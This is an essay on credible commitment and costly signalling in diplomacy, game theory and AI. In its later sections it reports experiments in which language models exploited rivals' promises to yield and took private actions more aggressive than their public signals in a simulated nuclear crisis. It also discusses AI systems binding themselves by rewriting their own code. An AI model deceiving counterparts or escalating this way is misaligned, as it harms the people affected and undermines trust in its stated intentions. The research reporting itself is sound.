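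Talk is unreliable evidence of commitment because a bluffer can use the same words as a sincere actor. Suppose that half of all governments would carry out a threat to retaliate. If announcing the threat has no downside and might work, the other half will announce it too. An enemy that hears the threat should still think the chance of retaliation is 50%.

Talk alone can sometimes be informative when more than one issue is at stake. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a model in which statements covering several issues convey information that a statement about one issue could not. For example, a government that can win only one of two concessions has a reason to name the one it values more. Its rival then learns which concession the government prefers, but not whether it would fight for either.

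### What a signal has to cost

A costly signal separates sincere actors from bluffers if

cost to a sincere actor < gain from being believed < cost to a bluffer.

Suppose a bluffer would gain 10 by winning a neighbour's trust and then breaking its promise. If breaking the promise brings a penalty of 15, the bluffer would end up 5 worse off, so it does not make the promise. With a penalty of 5, it would still gain 5 overall, so it makes the same promise as a sincere actor. A sincere actor can accept either penalty because it expects to keep its word. The penalty also has to be likely. If others detect and punish only 60% of broken promises, a penalty of 15 averages 9, which is less than the 10 the bluffer gains.

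Money spent in advance costs a sincere actor and a bluffer the same, so it can separate them only if the sincere actor gains more from being believed. That is plausible for threats. A defender that would fight for a territory might value it at 20, and one that would not might value it at 10, so only the first would spend 15 to protect it. With promises, the bluffer may have more to gain. If being trusted is worth 6 to both actors and betrayal is worth another 10 to the bluffer, the bluffer will pay any sum that a sincere actor would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem for promises not to use powerful AI against rivals, where the gains from betrayal could be enormous.

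*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to signal a commitment. Sinking costs means incurring a cost in advance, whatever happens later, while tying hands means arranging a cost that the actor incurs only if it breaks the commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of signal, based on when the actor incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later actions.

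| Kind of signal | When the actor pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Running that base year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | Building shelters that would make a war less deadly |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it avoids the cost | Pledging in public to defend an ally |

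The instalments a government pays to show commitment can be large. Quek estimates that maintaining one American nuclear base in Europe costs about $260 million a year. But a government can stop paying, so it may have to bind itself to keep paying before others will believe that it will.

Reducible costs may explain why some fairly cheap gestures impress opponents. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation reduced the harm the United States would suffer in a war without improving its odds of winning. Just before Khrushchev wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Reports of a heightened nuclear alert and an imminent American attack on Cuba arrived with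 it, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hospital report. A state that threatens extinction can't use this kind of signal, because no preparation would reduce the harm it would suffer by carrying out the threat.

Most real signals both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops does both, because it is costly and also improves the chance of winning a war. Leaders can bluff in his model of such signals, which they never do in Fearon's model, where each signal has only one of the two effects.

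Quek tested the four kinds separately on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 (extremely costly). They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

| Kind of signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
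|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Except with reducible costs, threats with a small cost were no more convincing than threats with none. Fearon had suspected this, since an actor that sends a half-hearted signal may reveal that it isn't willing to send a full one. At the highest cost, reducible costs scored almost the same as tied hands, which makes their advantage less clear. Even among the four threats with no cost, ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording probably affected the answers.

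Decision-makers seem to respond in much the same way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals made a leader seem more resolved.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

A public pledge binds a leader only if somebody will punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers by not following through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) reports that Fearon introduced the term in 1994 and used it to help explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Voters can punish an elected leader who backs down, so other governments have more reason to believe that leader's threats.

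Survey experiments suggest that voters punish leaders who fail to act. In one, Michael Tomz described a president who threatens to drive out an invading army and then does nothing. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, report that Americans disapproved more strongly if the story mentioned 20 American deaths in the initial fighting. British respondents reacted similarly to a prime minister who failed to act against a terrorist group after four pilots died.

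Going to war can also lose a leader public support, so these results don't establish that a threat is credible. Suppose a president would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 15 by fighting an unpopular war. The president would still be better off backing down, and an opponent who reads the polls can predict this. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, identified this gap in Tomz's work and ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

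Voters may also dislike a threat more than a retreat from it. Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapproved of a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices. Leaders can also limit the disapproval they face for backing down. Reiter and Poast cite surveys in which a president's explanation significantly reduced it.

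Historians have found less support for the theory than survey researchers have. Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, as Quek notes, found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Leaders who expect to be punished severely for backing down may avoid making threats they might have to abandon. This could explain why punished leaders are rare, but not why Trachtenberg found so little sign that fear of domestic punishment decided what leaders did or what their opponents believed.

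### Do tripwires work?

A government can also commit itself to fight by stationing a tripwire force, a body of troops too small to stop an attack, where an attacker would have to kill some of them. Their deaths are supposed to make it politically impossible for their government to stay out of the war. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where about 12,000 troops from the Western allies, 7,000 of them American, faced the Soviet army.

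Slantchev adds that such a force works like plate glass, which an intruder can't get through quietly. Without the force, an aggressor can use salami tactics, taking a series of steps that are each too small to trigger the threat. The aggressor might send military advisers, then tanks for training, and then close a road. With foreign troops in the way, it would have to attack openly and in strength.

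A tripwire force deters an attack only if its soldiers' deaths would draw the defender into war and the attacker finds that prospect discouraging. Reiter and Poast doubt both conditions. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after attacks on them in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, with no public backlash. By late October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. None of these men were guarding an ally's border, so the cases show only that military deaths don't always lead to war.

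Surveys have tested the effect more directly. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea...* (2018) reports that support for defending a country under attack was about 3 percentage points higher if American troops were stationed there, whether they numbered a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points. Telling people that the intervention would probably fail, rather than almost certainly succeed, lowered support by about 15 points.

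Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) that attacks on troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for reputation did. Their later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concluded that the effect was at best far weaker than many analysts assume. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues instead that nationalism makes even a small force a binding commitment. The surveys can't rule this out, since reading about invented deaths may not provoke the anger that real ones would.

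Even a defender who is sure to respond may not deter an attacker who expects to win before the response arrives. In March 1949, Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that there were between 500 and 2,400 Americans in the South. Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950, after Kim had assured him that it would be over within days. Stalin stressed that the Americans should have no time to "come to their senses".

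The United States did enter the war, so the expectation that it might fight was correct, but the few troops left in Korea did not prevent the attack. Reiter and Poast conclude that troops deter by changing the likely course of the fighting rather than by dying. Korea is suggestive evidence for this, although the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won in China between Kim's two requests. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

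They also question Schelling's interpretation of Berlin. Soviet and East German records show no plan to invade West Berlin, so they argue that the garrison had no attack to deter. But a government may not bother to plan an attack it considers hopeless. Reiter's *Tripwire Force Deployments* (2025) shows that in the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders tried to reduce the chance that troop deaths would drag them into war. He takes this as evidence that they did not want to tie their hands, which seems right, but it also suggests they thought troop deaths might drag them into war.

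Statistical studies disagree about which forces deter. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) found that some forces stationed near an ally deter attacks on it, but that the evidence was weaker for more mobile forces. *Armor units outperform airborne, Air Force and Navy in deterring aggression overseas* (Vandiver, 2020) reports that troops with tanks and artillery deterred better than light infantry. Breaking Defense's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* describes research in which permanent deployments had little effect but sending an aircraft carrier group worked. These comparisons are difficult because governments tend to station troops where they expect trouble. Even if the tank result is right, it doesn't show why tanks deter. They are harder to withdraw than ships, which makes them a stronger signal of commitment,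 but they are also better at stopping an invasion.

### Bluffing and reneging

Schelling observed that nations have been known to bluff, and also to make threats sincerely and "change their minds when the chips were down". After a broken promise, outsiders may never learn whether it was a bluff or a change of mind. The difference matters when they decide what assurance to ask for.

Sunk costs can expose a bluffer because they show how much an actor cares now. They don't stop the actor from breaking its commitment if it later changes its mind, nor do they stop a successor who never cared. Even if a signal proves that a government is sincere, that government may be replaced by one willing to break the promise. If the chance of this is 10% each year, it is 41% over five years.

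A signal that would be credible from an unchanging actor may fail when the people in charge, or their aims, can change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A company's safety policy has the same weakness if later managers can rewrite it.

A penalty for breaking the promise can restrain both bluffers and successors, as long as it exceeds the gain from breaking it. If the penalty is 15 and the gain is 10, even a cynical successor keeps the promise. If a new discovery raises the gain to 20, even a government that made the promise in good faith may break it. Rivals who mainly fear a change of mind should therefore focus less on the leader's sincerity and more on who would penalize the next leader and whether the penalty would still exceed the gain.

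A bluff can also become a real commitment. In his speech of 22 October 1962, Kennedy said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This fitted badly with his policy of proportionate responses. Schelling did not know whether Kennedy meant it, but he thought officials would have treated even empty rhetoric as policy during a crisis. The statement had made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

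### Why vague commitments are weak

A government can escape punishment for breaking a promise by making the breach hard to prove. Suppose a laboratory promises to stop its work "if the risks become unacceptable", and breaking that promise would bring it a gain of 10 and a penalty of 15. If it carries on after an accident, it can say that the risks are still acceptable, and perhaps 40% of the people who could punish it will disagree. If the penalty shrinks in proportion, it falls to 6, which is too small to outweigh the gain. If the laboratory had instead promised to stop after any leak confirmed by an outside inspector, perhaps 90% would agree that it had broken its word, and the penalty would be 13.5.

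A vague promise is less convincing than a specific one because the penalty for breaking it is smaller. It also attracts more bluffers, since they risk less by making it.

Military alliances are often vague in this way. Reiter finds that every alliance formed since 1945 has flexible wording that lets members decide whether staying out of a war would violate the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide what kind of help is appropriate. Reiter also finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in that period, but this is weak evidence of how strongly the treaties bind their members, because the wording makes a clear violation very difficult.

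Reiter thinks states write treaties this way because they fear having to fight the wrong war more than they fear being doubted. He thinks they prefer sinking costs to tying hands for the same reason, since money already spent does not oblige them to fight. This challenges Fearon's advice to leaders, though not necessarily his logic, because a device can work and still be too dangerous to use.

Vagueness weakens a threat less when the punishment is severe, because even a modest chance of retaliation can be enough to deter, as with Britain's sealed letters. But an aggressor can exploit unclear wording by starting with a step that may not count as an attack. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because somebody saw a loophole that the defender had not closed.

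## What happens when both sides commit?

Closing every loophole in a commitment is dangerous if the opponent has done the same. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve (yield) or drive straight on (stand firm). In the table, Row's payoff comes first, and *D* is greater than 1.

| | Column yields | Column stands firm |
|---|---|---|
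| Row yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row stands firm | 1, −1 | −*D*, −*D* |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Column stands firm with probability *p*, Row's average payoff is −*p* from yielding and 1 − *p* − *pD* from standing firm. These payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/*D*, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver stands firm with that probability and they crash with probability 1/*D*². Slantchev's crisis, in which each side escalated one time in five, is this game with *D* = 5, and it ends in disaster 4% of the time. If *D* is 1,000, the chance falls to one in a million, because a worse crash makes both drivers more cautious.

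A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, like the side in Slantchev's crisis that first destroyed its own ability to back down. But if both drivers do this before either has seen the other do it, they will certainly crash. The size of *D* can no longer keep them from crashing, because neither can still choose to swerve.

Sensible players can both end up committed. Suppose each side must decide whether to bind itself without knowing what the other is doing. Afterwards, a side that is still free sees whether its opponent is bound, and if neither is, they play the mixed equilibrium. With *D* = 5, each side binds itself with probability 3/13, or about 23%, in the symmetric equilibrium. The chance of a crash rises from 4% to 7.7%, and each side's average payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.38. With *D* = 1,000, the chance of a crash roughly doubles, to two in a million. A commitment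 device therefore helps a side if only that side has one, but when both have one, both would be better off if neither did.

### The race to commit first

In practice, nobody sets a moment at which both sides must decide. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this creates pressure to commit as early as possible. The argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

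A commitment influences only those who have learned of it or predicted it, so an agent may gain by committing "first" in the sense of before it finds out what its rival has done, even if the rival committed earlier. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. An agent that resolved always to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance would be making many commitments at once, based on what it understood at the time.

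In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each decide, long before they meet, to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained.

These standards can clash. Suppose two parties can share 10 units and get nothing if they disagree, and are alike except that the second can use no more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.25 and the second 3.75, which is 62.5% of the maximum for both. If each has committed to fight for the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.25 and they fight, even though each asked only for a share that is fair under a respectable theory.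 Kahn's pair of Doomsday Machines would have failed in a similar way, because each machine's list of forbidden acts included building the other.

One reply is that agents intelligent enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. That assumes they become wise before they feel pressure to commit, and Kokotajlo argues that the pressure comes early. A second reply is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but people are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made the threat binding. An AI system might bind itself by altering its own code, and it might also be harder to retaliate against. The second reply therefore assumes that machines will share these human weaknesses or be equally restrained by something else.

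*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, offered a third reply, that an agent can avoid being influenced by a rival's commitment by making its own before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and instead made the narrower claim that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

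A graded response can limit the damage from a small overlap in demands. In the bargaining example, the first party thinks the second deserves 3.75. If the second demands 5, the first can accept with a probability just under 75%, so that the second gets slightly less than 3.75 on average. Talks then fail about a quarter of the time instead of always. This works well when failure means a lost deal, but a 25% chance of war is still far too high.

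A compulsory delay before commitments become final could also help, if each side could see the other's commitment during that time and withdraw its own. This assumes that both sides accept the delay and that neither can secretly bind itself outside it, which is itself a commitment problem. Kokotajlo describes the whole argument as strong claims "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is big. The argument still shows that making commitments easier is not always an improvement.

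### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

A driver could instead promise to swerve if the other driver does. Conditional commitments like this can be incoherent. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, imagine two shops that each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's move, their promises do not determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves keeps both promises.

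Their solution is to make each commitment respond to the other side's commitment instead of its final action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers of two known types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer, whichever type the other hires, so both hire flexible lawyers and the lawyers cooperate.

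Computer programs can do the same job without lawyers. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. Suppose mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A program that always cooperates is as easy to exploit as any other unconditional vow, so Tennenholtz's program follows this rule instead:

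*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. It avoids the circularity because the program compares the two texts without predicting what the other program will do.

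Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs like this can sustain the payoffs of any strategies the players could play, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to minimize its payoff. Kalai and colleagues extended the result, for two players, to outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one of their games, two firms get 1 each if both enter a market, but a firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A lottery over which firm enters gives each 5 on average. The two commitments can generate the draw jointly, so neither firm controls it.

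The theorem's generality is also a weakness. In chicken, a driver whose opponent is certain to stand firm can still get −1 by yielding, so any outcome that gives both drivers at least −1 can be an equilibrium. These outcomes include one driver always winning as well as both yielding. The theorem shows that fair cooperation is possible, but it doesn't give the players a reason to choose it over extortion, and they could race to submit the program that favours them.

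A mismatch between programs is also far more dangerous in chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld (2018) notes in *Robust program equilibrium* that Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one player adds a stray space in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs defect, which leaves the players no worse off than if they had never used programs. In chicken, the equivalent rule is to yield to an exact copy and otherwise stand firm, so a stray space causes a crash.

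A fractional threat reduces this danger. The program can yield to an exact copy and stand firm with probability π against anything else. As in Schelling's game, the lowest π that deters an opponent from always standing firm is 1/(1 + *D*). With *D* = 5, that is 1/6, and two programs that accidentally fail to match crash once in 36 times instead of every time.

Another fix is to have each program run the other and copy its move, instead of comparing their texts. Two such programs would run each other forever unless each had a small chance of cooperating without running the other. If that chance is 5%, the runs eventually end, and a player who always defects against such a program gets an average payoff of only 1.15.

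### What has to be checked

All these results assume that the program a player reads is the one that will run. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that this kind of commitment becomes unreliable when a player cannot fully inspect the code or when someone can change it afterward.

How much this matters depends on the harm from being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the other player might secretly replace the matching program with one that always defects. Submitting Tennenholtz's program is still better than always defecting if the chance of a replacement is below two in three. If the exploited player gets −100 instead of 0, that chance has to be below 2%.

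Secure hardware can provide part of this assurance. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A procedure called remote attestation can prove to an outsider which code is running inside it. Schlegel and Sun report that running AI models this way on recent NVIDIA chips slows them by no more than 7%. They also list demonstrated attacks that extract secrets from such hardware by observing its timing or patterns of memory use.

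Proof that a file is unchanged also isn't enough to predict what it will do. Tennenholtz's program is a few lines long and has no loops, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and a rival could have all of them and still be unable to predict the model's decisions.

Finally, something has to carry out the program's decision, and Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to do so. If a government's program returns "stop", officials still have to stop, and they face the same temptations as before. Program equilibrium is therefore most plausible where the software itself acts, for example by controlling a payment or a data centre's power supply. Conditional pauses between AI developers are harder, because much of what each side would need to check is human conduct.

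### How AI models handle threats and promises

AI systems may themselves become parties to such commitments. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list commitment and trust among seven factors that could cause groups of AI agents to fail. They worry that agents will be unable to make credible commitments, and so miss mutual gains, but also that agents will use commitments for extortion or bind themselves rigidly to a mistake. Some of the research they suggest would make commitments easier, by letting agents inspect or simulate one another, while some would make them harder, by limiting agents' power to commit and keeping humans in the loop. They also observe that developers mostly test systems in isolation.

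Two experiments from 2026 partly fill that gap, though developers have since released newer models than those tested. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games, including 379 versions of chicken and 490 of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each scenario, the same model advised both sides separately. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the chicken scenarios but only 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

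The researchers then tested five additions to the scenarios on six of the models. One told the model that the other party had sent a private message saying it would cooperate, and another that the other party had signed a binding contract to do so, with large penalties. Across all the games, contracts raised the share of socially best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five. The largest gain, 31 points, came from telling the model that a respected mediator recommended cooperating, which may mostly show that models follow expert advice.

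In chicken, the promises increased crashes from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models often drove straight when they predicted that the other driver would swerve. Driving straight is the best reply to a driver who really will swerve, but both drivers received the same assurance. The contracts also existed only in the text, so a driver who had supposedly signed one could still go straight. Real contracts binding both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash. The 38% is therefore a poor estimate of how often contracts fail. It is better evidence that these models exploit a rival's promise to yield, and that an unconditional promise is the wrong kind to make to them.

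*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer conflicts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

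Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

The models' promises were unreliable in ways a rival would find hard to detect. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Its reliability at low levels was therefore a poor guide to its behavior at higher ones, as can also be true of states. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint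 for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats.

Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. The evidence for this is thin, partly because each pairing played only one game. When Claude played itself, both sides were rated highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, and two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games seem to have differed because GPT-5.2 was believed mainly when it signalled restraint.

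The simulation tested talk more than commitment, because a model could announce a threat but had no way to bind itself to carry it out. Its opponent therefore had good reason to doubt the threat. The setup may also have encouraged aggression, since the games had winners and losers and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. No human players took part for comparison.

A model's instructions may matter as much as the model itself. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98% to zero. To rely on such a model's promise, a rival would need to verify both the model and the text it would be given.

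## Should a decision about a dangerous technology be put to a lottery?

The lotteries described so far put pressure on somebody else, but an actor can also let chance decide what happens to its own project. Two proposals took this idea to extremes. Under one, a card draw would have decided whether to close the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The other would settle important decisions by measuring a quantum particle, in the hope that humanity survives in at least some branches of the universe.

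### A card that could close the collider

The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya wanted to test for backward causation, in which the future influences the past, rather than to make the Large Hadron Collider safer. CERN built the collider partly to find the Higgs boson. In Nielsen and Ninomiya's model, histories of the universe in which machines produce large numbers of Higgs bosons are extremely improbable, so something should go wrong with any such machine. They pointed to the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which the US Congress cancelled after a quarter of the tunnel had been built.

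In *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2007) proposed drawing a card from a large stack to decide how CERN could use the collider. Most cards would allow free use, a few would limit it, and one might order the collider to close. They suggested a closure probability of about 5 in a million. Since the collider was worth about 3.3 billion Swiss francs, the draw would cost about 17,000 francs on average. If their theory was right, a restricting card could come up despite the odds, because obeying it would be one way to keep Higgs bosons from ever appearing.

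They also argued that the draw might prevent damage. If the theory was right and no card stopped the collider, an explosion or a political crisis might stop it instead. Let *r* be the probability that the theory is right, *a* the probability of an ordinary failure, and *d* the extra damage from an accident, measured in colliders. They found that the probability of closure that minimises the average loss is

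*p* = √(*ard*) − *a*,

which is positive only if *r* is greater than *a*/*d*. With *d* at 10 and *r* at one in a million, a value they used as an illustration, the chance of an ordinary failure would have to be below one in 100,000. Few complex machines are that reliable. If the chance was 1%, the draw would do more harm than good on average, and the only reason left for holding it would be to test the theory.

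Nielsen and Ninomiya argued in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!* (2009) that CERN would gain whichever card it drew. An ordinary card would count against their theory at almost no cost, and a restricting card would reveal backward causation, perhaps a greater discovery than the Higgs boson. A restricting card would also be better evidence than an accident, because everyone would know the odds of drawing it, while nobody can say how likely Congress was to cancel a collider. The one bad outcome they admitted was drawing a restricting card by chance, so they wanted the odds of this to be very low.

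A needless closure is very unlikely before the draw, but not once a closing card has appeared. Suppose the chance of drawing a closing card by luck is five in a million, and the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and would guarantee a closing card if it was. In a million such draws, luck would account for about five closing cards and the theory for one. If CERN closed its collider after drawing a closing card, there would therefore be a five-in-six chance that the card was just luck. If the collider also had a 1% chance of an ordinary failure, the theory, if right, would usually stop it through a failure instead, and the chance that a drawn closing card was due to the theory would be only about one in 10,000.

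*Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal* (Nielsen and Ninomiya, 2008) calls its own model "extremely unlikely to be true" and recommends a lottery in which mild restrictions on the collider are more likely than closure.

### What the critics said

Silagadze (2010), in *LHC card games*, objected that nothing in the theory makes a card more likely than terrorists to close the collider, since either would prevent it from producing Higgs bosons. Nielsen and Ninomiya had assumed that the relative chances of a card or an accident stopping the collider would match their ordinary odds. On that assumption, if the chance of an accident was 1%, an accident was 2,000 times more likely than the card to stop it.

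The physicist Sean Carroll was more sympathetic. In Preposterous Universe's *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!*, he called the theory crazy "but not crackpot" and put its chance of being right below one in a million. He noted that the draw could work only if CERN sincerely intended to obey it. A reader objected that cosmic rays must already have produced far more Higgs bosons than the collider ever would.

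Nielsen and Ninomiya (2010), in *Backward Causation in Complex Action Model*, answered that sources of cosmic rays might happen to point away from stars and planets. To explain why the Tevatron, an American accelerator, had run normally despite probably producing several thousand Higgs bosons, they suggested that this number might be too small to matter. Both answers were possible, but they made the theory harder to test with anything except the new collider. CERN never held the draw. It found the Higgs boson in 2012 and has since produced millions of them, which should practically never happen under the theory.

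Four physics students at Leicester tried the card game with a random number generator. *A2_6 Do not shut down the LHC!* (Evill, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reports that they got the results ordinary probability predicts. But their draw could not affect the collider, so they would have got ordinary results even if the theory were true.

The need for a sincere promise makes the card draw resemble Newcomb's problem. There, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Once the boxes are in front of you, taking both gets you $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box usually find the million. CERN would similarly gain by ignoring a closing card once it had been drawn. But if CERN was going to ignore the card, drawing it would not prevent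 the production of Higgs bosons, so the theory would give no reason to expect that card.

The cases differ because Newcomb's problem requires an accurate predictor but no backward causation. David Edmonds argued in the New Statesman (2025), after conversations with the philosopher Huw Price, that the paradox disappears if present choices can affect the past, because taking one box would then cause the million to be there. Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory assumes such an influence, so anyone who believed it would have an ordinary causal reason to obey the card and would not need functional decision theory's reasoning about policies.

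### Splitting a decision between branches of the universe

Uehiro Centre's *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth* recalls Hans Moravec's 1988 suggestion that repeated accelerator failures might be a sign that a working accelerator would destroy the Earth. If it would, and there were many parallel worlds, people would survive only in the worlds where the accelerator had failed. The post estimates that it would take about 30 failed starts in a row, for unrelated reasons, to make an explanation of this kind more likely than not.

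In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (Measure is unceasing, 2022), Nuño Sempere proposed using quantum measurements to make decisions that could affect extinction risk. He assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Choosing the colour of a house this way would create branches with almost the same risk of extinction. But if a measurement decided whether a large donor funded an AI company, the branches might face different risks, and humanity might survive in one but not another.

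Suppose a measurement creates two branches of equal weight, and extinction has a 50% chance in each. If the two always share the same fate, there is a 50% chance that at least one survives. If their fates are independent, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both go extinct, and so a 75% chance that at least one survives.

The cases in between depend on the correlation between the two fates, ρ. Counting extinction as 1 and survival as 0, each branch has a variance of 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25ρ. The chance that both go extinct is then 0.25 + 0.25ρ, and the chance that at least one survives is

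1 − (0.25 + 0.25ρ) = 0.75 − 0.25ρ.

| Correlation | Both survive | Only one survives | Neither survives | At least one survives | Average share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last column is the same in every row because splitting changes only how the fates of the two branches are correlated. A person in either branch still has a 50% chance of survival, as Sempere acknowledged. The chance that at least one branch goes extinct also rises from 50% to 75%, so somebody who values the survival of at least one branch for its own sake should perhaps care about that too.

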